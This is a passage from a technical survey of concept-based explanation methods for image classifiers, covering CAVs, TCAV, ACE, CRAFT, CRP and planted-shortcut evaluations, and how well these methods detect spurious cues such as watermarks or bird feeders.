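To test this, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin, and took the change in activations as the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to it than ordinary probes were in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets. Ordinary probes were better at separating images with and without the concept, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for detection. On synthetic birds, where a single part determined the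 class, pattern-based CAVs gave the strongest possible TCAV result for all three networks, while ordinary probes did so for only one.

Averaging does not remove a cue that is more common in one set than in the other. When all the striped examples are at (3, 3) and all the plain ones at (1, 1), the difference between the means is (2, 2), the same mixture of stripes and grass as before. This may be why the difference-of-means vectors in the table above had slightly lower hard accuracy and segmentation scores than standard probes. More examples from the same source did not help these vectors. If 99 of 100 horses stand on pastures, the one exception barely changes the average.

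### Concepts that fill a region

Both kinds of CAV assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives a counterexample in which a network distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows, and the activations for each animal form a cluster. If the four clusters are at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, a straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

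Crabbé and van der Schaar's alternative, the concept activation region (CAR), uses a classifier with a curved boundary, so the region for "striped" can include both clusters. The TCAR score for a class is the share of its images whose activations fall inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that CARs describe the spread of concepts more accurately than CAVs and that TCAR scores agree more closely with human annotations.

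However, TCAR's formula does not include the class score, so it measures something different from TCAV. A high TCAR value for zebras means that the network represents zebra images similarly to the striped examples, whether or not it uses that similarity to recognise zebras. If stripes and grass always appear together in the examples, a curved boundary can also separate images by grass as easily as by stripes.

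### The choice of probe dataset

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier using two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", they computed one CAV from each dataset. A concept's two CAVs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Yet the probes detected their concepts well within each dataset, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

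Low similarity alone does not prove that two vectors have different meanings, since many boundaries can separate the same images. But an explanation that does not use CAVs also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels. For "corn field", the most important concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

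One recommendation is to use a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. This keeps the activations within the range that the classifier normally produces, but if the training data contain an ambiguous link, a similar probe dataset will probably contain it too.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the choice of negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues found that probes for clinical concepts in a skin-cancer classifier were 50% to 65% accurate with random images as negatives, and 60% to 75% accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Probes for possible shortcuts, such as a ruler in the picture, were 80% to 90% accurate.

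Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether classifiers use the concepts in such explanations to recognise classes. They compared how well models could learn the concepts and the classes, using average precision adjusted for label frequency. The median was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On the CUB birds it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than the toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door concepts listed in one explanation of it. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it is unlikely to depend on recognising the bathtub first. For scenes, however, the comparison favours the classes, because a whole network had learned them, while the concept predictors were linear models on fixed features. A classifier can also recognise a class reliably by combining several weak cues.

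Long lists of concepts are hard for people to use. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check, 61.0% with 16, and 56.8% with 32. The median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. The class implied by their answers matched the classifier's choice among four classes about 64% of the time, regardless of the number of concepts. People who saw only example images for each class chose correctly 60.0% of the time. When participants weighed simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, while the usual concept bottleneck model for the CUB bird dataset has 112.

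### Wrong concept or wrong vector

A surprising TCAV score can mean that the classifier uses the wrong concept, or that the concept activation vector (CAV) represents the wrong concept. A wrong CAV is an error in the explanation, so the fix is better example images, not retraining the classifier. Sorting images by their similarity to the CAV is a simple way to check it, and can also reveal biased examples.

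Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, changed TCAV's results by subtly altering the concept images, without changing the classifier. The alterations moved the images' activations towards those of unrelated images, and TCAV then no longer indicated that stripes mattered for recognising zebras. The researchers also made "corgi" seem important for recognising honeycombs by moving the activations of corgi pictures towards those of honeycomb textures. Images altered using one network also distorted TCAV's results on two networks with other designs, so an attacker who can tamper with the concept images may not need access to the classifier under test.

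Correlations in the example images can cause the same error without an attacker. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without microscope-lens artefacts, so it could not have learned to use the lens as a shortcut. They then examined the classifier with test images in which they increased the correlation between the lens and melanoma, up to 0.94. The lens's importance, as measured by a linear probe, rose with the correlation to as much as 12% of the total across all concepts and classes. Ordinary and pattern-based CAVs also identified the lens as important.

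ICON analyzes all the concepts and the class together, measuring how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. It assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. In the last two layers, it attributed less than 1% of the variation to the lens. Assigning shared variation this way reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a real shortcut that nearly always occurs with a stronger concept. Like CAVs, ICON can miss concepts that the network does not represent linearly.

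Evidence that the classifier itself is at fault has to come from its behaviour. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Kim and colleagues found a high TCAV score for a type of aneurysm in the mild grade, although doctors associate this sign with a more severe grade. The network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, which fits the TCAV result. Rane and colleagues had stronger evidence for a network that predicts binge drinking from brain scans. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on a smaller sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

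## Concepts extracted from a network without labels

A concept activation vector (CAV) can test only a concept that someone has already thought of, so it is little help in finding a shortcut that nobody suspects. Concept extraction instead searches a trained network's activations for patterns that recur across many images and estimates how much each pattern matters to a class. A person then looks at example images of each pattern and names it.

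### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, an early and influential extraction method. It explains one class at a time:

1. Cut photographs of the class into segments of several sizes. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool built on ACE, by default takes 50 photographs and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill the space around it with a plain colour, and record the activations in one layer.
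3. Group segments with similar activations. *ConceptExplainer* makes 10 groups.
4. Discard segments that don't resemble the rest of their group, and groups that come from too few photographs.
5. Use each remaining group as the example images for a CAV, and compute its TCAV score for the class.

Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so its segments form a group. Grass that appears in only one photograph doesn't form a group, so ACE removes it. Asphalt is not part of a van, so ACE can also reveal that a network relies on the background. However, the clean-up step could remove a shortcut that occurs in only a few photographs.

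The results also depend on how well the segments follow real objects and on whether the network's measure of similarity matches human judgement. The plain filling is another weakness, because the network may react to its colour or to the outline of the segment.

### Splitting activations into parts

ACE puts each segment into a single group, even if the segment shows both stripes and grass. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, describe a method that can find several concepts in one piece of an image. It starts with all the images that the network assigns to a class, including the wrong ones, because mistakes can expose shortcuts. It cuts rectangular crops from them, which need no filling, and records the crops' activations in a matrix A with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and minimise

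½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains.

In the layer with one activation for stripes and one for grass, three crops might have the activations (3, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2). The concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce all three, and the last crop contains 3 units of stripes and 2 of grass. But if every crop shows both in equal amounts, such as (3, 3) and (1, 1), the single concept (1, 1) reproduces them all, and the data give no reason to split it. Cropping helps when the two cues lie in different places, because some crops then show only one of them, but it can't separate cues in the same place, such as the colour and pattern of a wing.

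When a concept still looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which that concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation on them in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the parts.

To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept i by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the class score Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is

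Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the variation in Y that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the random multipliers applied to two concepts, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The index also works for the rule "A or B". TCAV would find no effect when both cues are fully visible, because the gradient there is zero. The random multipliers weaken both cues, and each gets an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the cues.

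In a test on more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance. Class scores fell faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol indices than by TCAV scores.

### Following one channel at a time

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, use the network's own units as concepts. Their method, CRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes a class score backwards to the pixels. In a convolutional network, each layer consists of channels, and each channel looks for the same pattern at every position in the image. CRP works in three steps:

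1. Propagate relevance from the class score back to the layer of interest.
2. Keep the relevance of one chosen channel and set that of all the others to zero.
3. Continue back to the pixels, which gives a map for that channel alone.

For a chosen channel c, the LRP rule becomes

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) δⱼ Rⱼ

where δⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to channel c and 0 otherwise. The sum of the map is the channel's contribution to the class score.

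To show what pattern the channel detects, CRP adds reference images, chosen because the channel was most relevant to a class in them. Earlier methods chose the images that activated the channel most strongly, but a channel can be highly active without affecting the prediction.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, ordinary LRP highlighted mainly the head. CRP separated the head highlights into channels for a red spot and for black eyes, and also found channels for dots on the torso. The dots contributed most to the prediction.

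### Where the names come from

ACE, CRAFT and CRP output images, and a person must decide what the images have in common. Achtibat and colleagues describe the names they gave to channels as subjective.

A concept's name can be too broad. In one VGG16 network, Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that responded to buttons or keys, which a person might merge into one "button" concept. But for a photograph of a laptop, the channel for rectangular keys counted towards the class "laptop" and two channels for round buttons counted against it. For a remote control, the roles were reversed. Calling all of these channels "button" would hide the difference the network uses to tell laptops from remote controls.

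A name can also be more specific than the evidence. A ResNet50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and CRAFT traced the mistake to two concepts that Fel and colleagues called "dirt" and "ski pants". They suggest that the network had learned from pictures of people clearing snow. The example crops may not show whether "ski pants", "thick trousers" or "legs against a pale background" is the right name, and a user would expect different mistakes depending on the name.

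Software can suggest names for concepts, but these can be wrong too. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a tool that compares each concept with common English words through CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The tool named a ball concept "balls", but it gave the name "rugby" to a concept that the researchers described as a person with a shirt, and "flexible" to one they described as limbs. Each name was the best of three suggestions.

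Two methods from 2026 start with the words. *ConEx* generates text attributes for each class and uses a segmentation network to look for them in the class's photographs. It keeps attributes that appear often and whose regions cover the object well. This ties each name to something visible, but the coverage rule disfavors background concepts, and many shortcuts are in the background. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* starts with CLIP's scores for how well each word matches an image, then adjusts them to reproduce the classifier's activations. In a check on 50 images, the adjusted scores followed the classifier's activations rather than CLIP's original scores. However, the adjustment could also move a concept away from its original word.

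### Shortcuts that nobody was looking for

Researchers call a classifier that gives the right answer for the wrong reason a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. Achtibat and colleagues found such a case in a VGG16 network that correctly recognised a safe in an ImageNet photograph. The saliency map highlighted a band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark. Reference images chosen by activation suggested that the most relevant channels in that band detected white strokes, while those chosen by relevance showed that the network mainly used these channels for written characters.

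Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes that relied on one of these channels. They found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, and the network used the channel to recognise those classes too. However, it also used the channel for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs, where thin white lines are good evidence, so removing the channel could harm those classes. After switching off the 20 most relevant channels one after another, the researchers concluded that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safe but had not decided the prediction.

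Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for shortcuts strong enough to trigger a class on their own. For each ImageNet class, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to split the class score into components:

class score = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

Each component captures one way the training images of the class differ. The researchers then started with a plain grey image and changed it to increase one component. If the result shows a bird feeder but no bird, and the network confidently labels it "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough for that label. This method requires a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to pixels, because for an ordinary network the generated image would look like noise.

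A machine-learning researcher examined ten components per class, each with its generated image, five training photographs and their Grad-CAM maps. This took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person then checked the results, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes. An earlier search with looser criteria had found 630 in 357 classes but missed the hummingbird feeder.

Feeders are visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and in no other class. The training set therefore contains hummingbirds with and without feeders, but no feeders without hummingbirds, so the rule "hummingbird or feeder" fits the training data as well as "hummingbird". Ordinary test images also lack feeders without hummingbirds, so test accuracy does not reveal the problem. Four different networks labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds, including some photographs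 that showed bees, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

To measure this more widely, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, which covers 100 pairs of a class and a spurious feature. Each pair has 75 real photographs that show the feature but not the class object. They score each network by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a higher class score to a genuine image of the class than to one with only the spurious feature. A network that ignored the feature should have an AUC close to 1.

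| Network | Images used in training | Mean AUC | Mean AUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |

ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the spurious features, such as flags and bird feeders, so it contains images of the kind that ImageNet lacks. SpuFix, a repair that needs no retraining, subtracts a spurious component from the class score whenever the component is positive. This lowered the robust ResNet50's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

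These scores do not measure how often shortcuts cause mistakes in everyday use, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it. They also collected 30 photographs for three of the pairs without using any network to select them. The robust ResNet50 still predicted the wrong class for 21 of these, and for 7 after SpuFix, so the selection did not create the shortcuts, at least for those three pairs.

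### Concept error and distinctiveness

Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, asked whether networks that confuse labels also have confused concepts. They trained ResNet50 and VGG16 on the 20 most common labels in MS-COCO, whose everyday scenes often contain several objects. For each network they compared a good version with a poor one saved from the same training run. The two versions of ResNet50 were 82.9% and 58.2% accurate. The study uses two measures of the extracted concepts:

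- Concept distinctiveness is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two concept vectors, D = 1 − (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖). It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.
- Concept error measures how much a prediction uses incorrect or irrelevant concepts. The reference answer includes only concepts that belong to the labelled object and excludes those from its surroundings, such as a road behind a car.

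With concepts from CRAFT, the results for the label "person" were as follows:

| Network | Concept error | Distinctiveness | Label confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, better version | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| ResNet50, worse version | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| VGG16, better version | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| VGG16, worse version | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Amjad and colleagues conclude that more distinct concepts reduce confusion. But they compared four versions of two networks, and the better versions are better at almost everything, so the comparison cannot show that distinctiveness is the cause. Two concepts can also be perfectly distinct and both be shortcuts.

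The concept errors are harder to trust. Amjad and colleagues decided themselves which concepts belonged to each object. They call this reference subjective and recommend a structured study with people. Two further tables, one for each version of ResNet50, give much higher errors for "person", with 0.73 for the better version and 0.81 for the worse one. Amjad and colleagues don't explain why the two sets of figures differ. The better version has the lower error in both sets, so the ranking may be sound, but the size of the error is uncertain.

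Their examples are useful for finding possible shortcuts. In MS-COCO, 91% of the images with a backpack also contain a person, and pictures of people dominate the concepts that VGG16 uses for "tennis racket". A ResNet50 was 96% accurate on a railway dataset for driverless trains, but CRP maps suggested that it relied heavily on platforms and staircases to predict "person". Neither is labeled in the data. Photographs of empty platforms would show whether the background alone can trigger the label, as the feeder photographs did for hummingbirds.

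### Two animals in the same pixels

Some concepts do not correspond to a piece of the image. In the well-known duck-rabbit drawing, the same lines form the duck's bill and the rabbit's ears. One way to tell the two readings apart is by the direction the animal seems to look. A saliency map could highlight the same pixels for "duck" and "rabbit".

In *Do you see what I see?*, Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to build a dataset of more than 200 illusions, each with one animal hidden in the body of another. They annotated each animal's eye position and gaze direction. When they applied ACE to the bird class, it found dots on the wings and some regions with no clear meaning, but neither eyes nor gaze. They attribute this to the way ACE builds concepts from image segments. Gaze direction is a relation between parts, so segmenting the image can destroy it.

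However, ACE is meant to find the concepts the network uses, which may differ from those a person uses. If the network ignores gaze, ACE should not report it. The examples from the bird class don't show whether ACE failed or the network never learned the concept.

Newen and colleagues tried to show that gaze matters by drawing arrows on the images, from the eye in the direction of gaze, and fine-tuning several ResNet and VGG networks on the marked images. Accuracy rose by more than 20%. Random marks elsewhere in the image did not help as much, so the gain did not come only from adding a mark. Arrow directions varied within each kind of animal, so a network could not identify the animal from the direction alone.

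Three of their other results suggest that the arrows mainly added a new cue. Marking only the eye worked better than drawing the arrow, and a rough mark near the eye was enough, which fits the simpler explanation that the marks indicated where one animal's head was. Accuracy did not measurably improve when the researchers instead gave the network the eye and gaze coordinates as numbers just before its final layer, although a network may have difficulty using numbers added so late. An explanation of one trained network's prediction also highlighted the arrow.

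The experiment therefore shows that networks can use gaze annotations, but not that they use gaze in unmarked pictures. A more direct test would be to redraw an illusion so that only the gaze changed, then check whether the prediction changed too. Moving the arrow from one animal to the other would instead test how strongly the network follows the arrow.

### Exact contributions and cleaner segments

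CRAFT explains an approximation of the network, because UWᵀ only approximates the activations A, which the classifier still uses. *FaCT* removes this mismatch by adding a sparse autoencoder to the network. The autoencoder describes the activations at each position with at most 8, 16 or 32 active concepts out of 8,192 or 16,384, and the later layers receive only the activations rebuilt from those concepts.

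The rest of the network consists of B-cos layers. For any given image, such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds no constant. The effect of several layers is then a single multiplication, which can be divided exactly among the inputs:

class score = Σₖ contribution of concept k

Each concept's activation is also an exact sum over pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, an early concept for yellow accounts for 4.3% of the class score.

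Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that adding the autoencoder lowered the networks' ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. Removing concepts in order of their exact contributions reduced class scores and accuracy faster than removing them in order of Sobol indices or gradients. The concepts were also more consistent from image to image, scoring 0.37 compared with 0.09 for the network's ordinary channels. The researchers calculated this score by comparing the regions where a concept was active, using features from another pretrained network, DINOv2, and subtracting the score of a random concept.

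An exact sum shows how much a concept contributed but not whether its name is right. High consistency doesn't show that either, since a watermark that looks the same in every photograph would be highly consistent. *FaCT* also requires B-cos layers, so it cannot give exact explanations of an ordinary classifier already in use.

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) instead improves ACE's segments. Its method, HU-MCD, uses the Segment Anything Model, which tends to follow the outlines of real objects and parts. HU-MCD also passes a mask through the network along with the image, so that later layers ignore most activations from outside the segment. This avoids filling the area around the segment with a plain colour. The mask lets through a narrow strip of the surroundings, because cutting exactly at the edge would lose the shape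 of small parts.

HU-MCD represents each group of segments by several directions instead of one, and keeps a separate remainder for everything the concepts don't cover. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the class score, so a user can see how much the concepts leave unexplained. This works only for a layer followed by linear operations, such as the last one before the class scores.

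Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD with a ResNet50 and ten ImageNet classes. In a study with 41 participants, people matched a highlighted region to the right one of five concepts 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE, and 31% with MCD, the earlier method on which HU-MCD builds. Their descriptions of the same concept were also more alike with HU-MCD, with an average similarity of 0.49, compared with 0.39 for ACE and 0.41 for MCD. Greater agreement on what to call a concept does not show that the network uses what the name describes.

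For the class "tailed frog", one of the extracted concepts was human hands, probably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. HU-MCD can calculate how much the hands contribute to the class score. Testing the classifier on photographs of hands without frogs would show whether hands alone are enough to trigger the label.

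## Tests of the detection methods with known shortcuts and with people

Nobody knows in advance which shortcuts an ordinary network has learned, so a method that finds none may have missed one. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut by adding a known cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class before training a model. They then train a second model on data in which the cue doesn't help predict the class. A detection method works if it points to the cue in the first model and not in the second.

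### Planting a cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set out the design that later tests have copied and criticised. They used x-rays of hands labelled by age group, x-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background, and each was paired with a single class.

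To confirm that a model depends on a cue, Adebayo and colleagues add the cue to images that lack it and that the model assigns to other classes, then measure the fraction that switch to the cue's class. If adding a tag switches 180 of 200 hand x-rays to "before puberty", the model's score is 0.90. The researchers treat a model as a shortcut model if it scores above 0.85, and as a clean model if it scores below 0.1 for every cue and class.

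They tested three families of methods. Feature attribution produces saliency maps. Concept activation means TCAV. Training-point ranking orders the training images by their estimated influence on the model's loss for one test image. For saliency maps, the main measures are similarities between pairs of maps, where 1 means identical:

- Known-cue detection compares the shortcut model's maps for images with the cue to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
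- Cause for concern compares the two models' maps for images without the cue. A high value is bad, because a user who sees only ordinary images would have no reason to worry about the shortcut model.
- False alarm compares the two models' maps for images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the map would implicate the cue even in a model that ignores it. A variant compares the clean model's maps to the ideal map.

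These are the results for the tag on hand x-rays:

| Method | Known-cue detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Clean model against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in the shortcut model, but they also highlighted it considerably in the clean one. On the dog photographs, the clean model's gradient maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the shortcut model's (0.71). No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

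The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Three of the four are below 0.4, which counts as weak similarity under Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb, so the two models' maps do differ on ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps do not expose an unknown cue. That conclusion can hold despite the difference, because a user normally has only one model and cannot compare its maps with those of a model trained without the cue. The maps of two models trained without the cue might also differ from each other.

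TCAV distinguished the models when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps, but it failed on the blur. When they tested only the ordinary clinical concepts, the results for the two models did not differ significantly, so TCAV did not indicate that a cue was missing from the list of tested concepts.

Training-point ranking responded to all three cues. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained it for the shortcut model than for the clean one. But a user who does not suspect the tag might only check that the top-ranked images belong to the right class, which can be falsely reassuring because every tagged training image belongs to the same class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a map that shows which part of a training image influenced the prediction. Its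 test adds a patch to dog pictures in the training set and then to pictures of ships. If the network has learned the shortcut, it should classify more of these ships as dogs, and the map should highlight the patch in the training image. Like the ranking test, this one starts from a picture that contains the cue.

### When the user does not know the cue

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median answers:

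| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV only made people less confident, lowering the median by one point compared with the clean model.

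Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain the evidence even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean models on computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations of 70 models of each, and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30.

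With maps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on another. Guessing would give 50%. On the second set, it was right at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes the cue had never marked. A person looking at those maps would see nothing unusual. With influential training images, the classifier was right 68% to 89% of the time across the two sets, and with extracted concepts, 57% to 74%.

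This answers a narrower question than the one a user faces. The classifier had been trained on 70 models with the cue it had to detect, whereas a hospital has one model and no such collection. Cardozo and colleagues do show that the earlier similarity measures need a baseline. In a toy task, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-cue detection. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities close to zero between random images, so the same value can mean different things in different experiments.

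### Informative regions and conspicuous ones

A tag is both informative and easy to see, and either property could explain why it is highlighted in a saliency map. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) separated these properties in *Feature salience*, using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was uninformative. A third set had no watermarks.

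The models trained with the informative watermark learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was uninformative and to 0.86 when it was absent. Models trained with the uninformative watermark had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was typically about 2 for images with the watermark and about 1 for the same images without it, whichever training set the model had learned from. They tested five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% to 3%. For an edge-detection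 filter, which does not use the model, the presence of the watermark explained 39%.

Reversing the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, left the pictures and the models' accuracy essentially unchanged. Yet Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three training sets. That fits its formula, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. In another experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, again regardless of what the model had learned.

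The map would be right to include an uninformative watermark if the model used those pixels to subtract the watermark from the fur underneath. But models that had never seen a watermark in training cannot have learned to do this, and they gave it even more importance than the other models did.

Clark and colleagues tested only one kind of convolutional network, used each method's default settings, and discarded the sign of the attributions. They did not test Grad-CAM, the source of most of the grounding scores for concept bottleneck models, and they explained class predictions rather than concept scores. Despite these limits, a highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the map would probably highlight it even if the classifier did not use it. The fall in AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 when the images were changed is much stronger evidence, and it did not depend on a map. A map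 that highlights a conspicuous part of a bird, such as a bright bill, may be weak evidence for the same reason.

### Birds with removable parts

Planted cues show whether a method finds a single piece of evidence. To test whether a method ranks several pieces correctly, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth built 50 species of cartoon-like bird in *FunnyBirds*. Each species is one of the 2,592 possible combinations of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings.

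Researchers can remove any part by rendering the bird again without it. The training set includes birds with missing parts, and the correct output for such a bird assigns equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. Removing the beak this way therefore produces an image like those the network was trained on, unlike covering the beak in a photograph with a black box.

The true importance of a part is how much the species score falls when that part is removed. Hesse and colleagues rank the five parts by this drop and again by the importance the explanation assigns them. They compare the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation ρ and convert it to a score of (1 + ρ)/2. If an explanation swaps the two most important parts and ranks the rest correctly, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

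All 24 combinations of method and network were weak at ranking image areas by importance. The methods tended to find the important areas but did not reliably show which mattered most. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. The order of the methods varied between networks, so a ranking of methods on one network may not hold for another. The dataset also revealed a problem with ProtoPNet, a model whose explanations match patches of an image to patches from training. Only 510 of 1,000 matches paired patches showing the same bird part, and about a quarter of the test patches touched no part.

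Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the ground truth depends on the assumption that the network processes each part separately. Suppose the beak and tail are enough to identify a species, and so are the wings and feet. Removing any one part may then barely change the score, as with the rule "A or B". A separate check handles this case by listing every sufficient set of parts and measuring how much of at least one set the explanation includes. FunnyBirds can reveal that a method fails even under controlled conditions, but a good score does not show that the method works on real photographs, where parts overlap and researchers cannot render the bird again with a part removed.

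### Rebuilding the prediction from the concepts

Extracted concepts allow a different kind of test. If a list of concepts and their importances really explains a network, a user should be able to calculate the network's output from it. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, do this with a surrogate, a simple formula that stands in for the network:

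estimated score for class i = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (amount of concept k in the image)

If an image contains 3 units of stripes with importance 2 and 1 unit of grass with importance 0.5, the estimated zebra score is 6.5. The SURF measure compares such estimates with the network's real scores for all classes. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives an error between 0 and 1. If the network's probabilities for three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the estimated ones are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2.

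Kumar and Ahuja prefer this to deleting concepts and watching the prediction deteriorate. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may disturb other concepts, and can produce activations unlike any the network normally has. They also checked the measures themselves. A perfect explanation, made from the network's own final weights, should have no error, and the error should rise as they replace first the importances and then the concepts with random values. These are the probability errors for SURF and for measures that came with two earlier extraction methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP:

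| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
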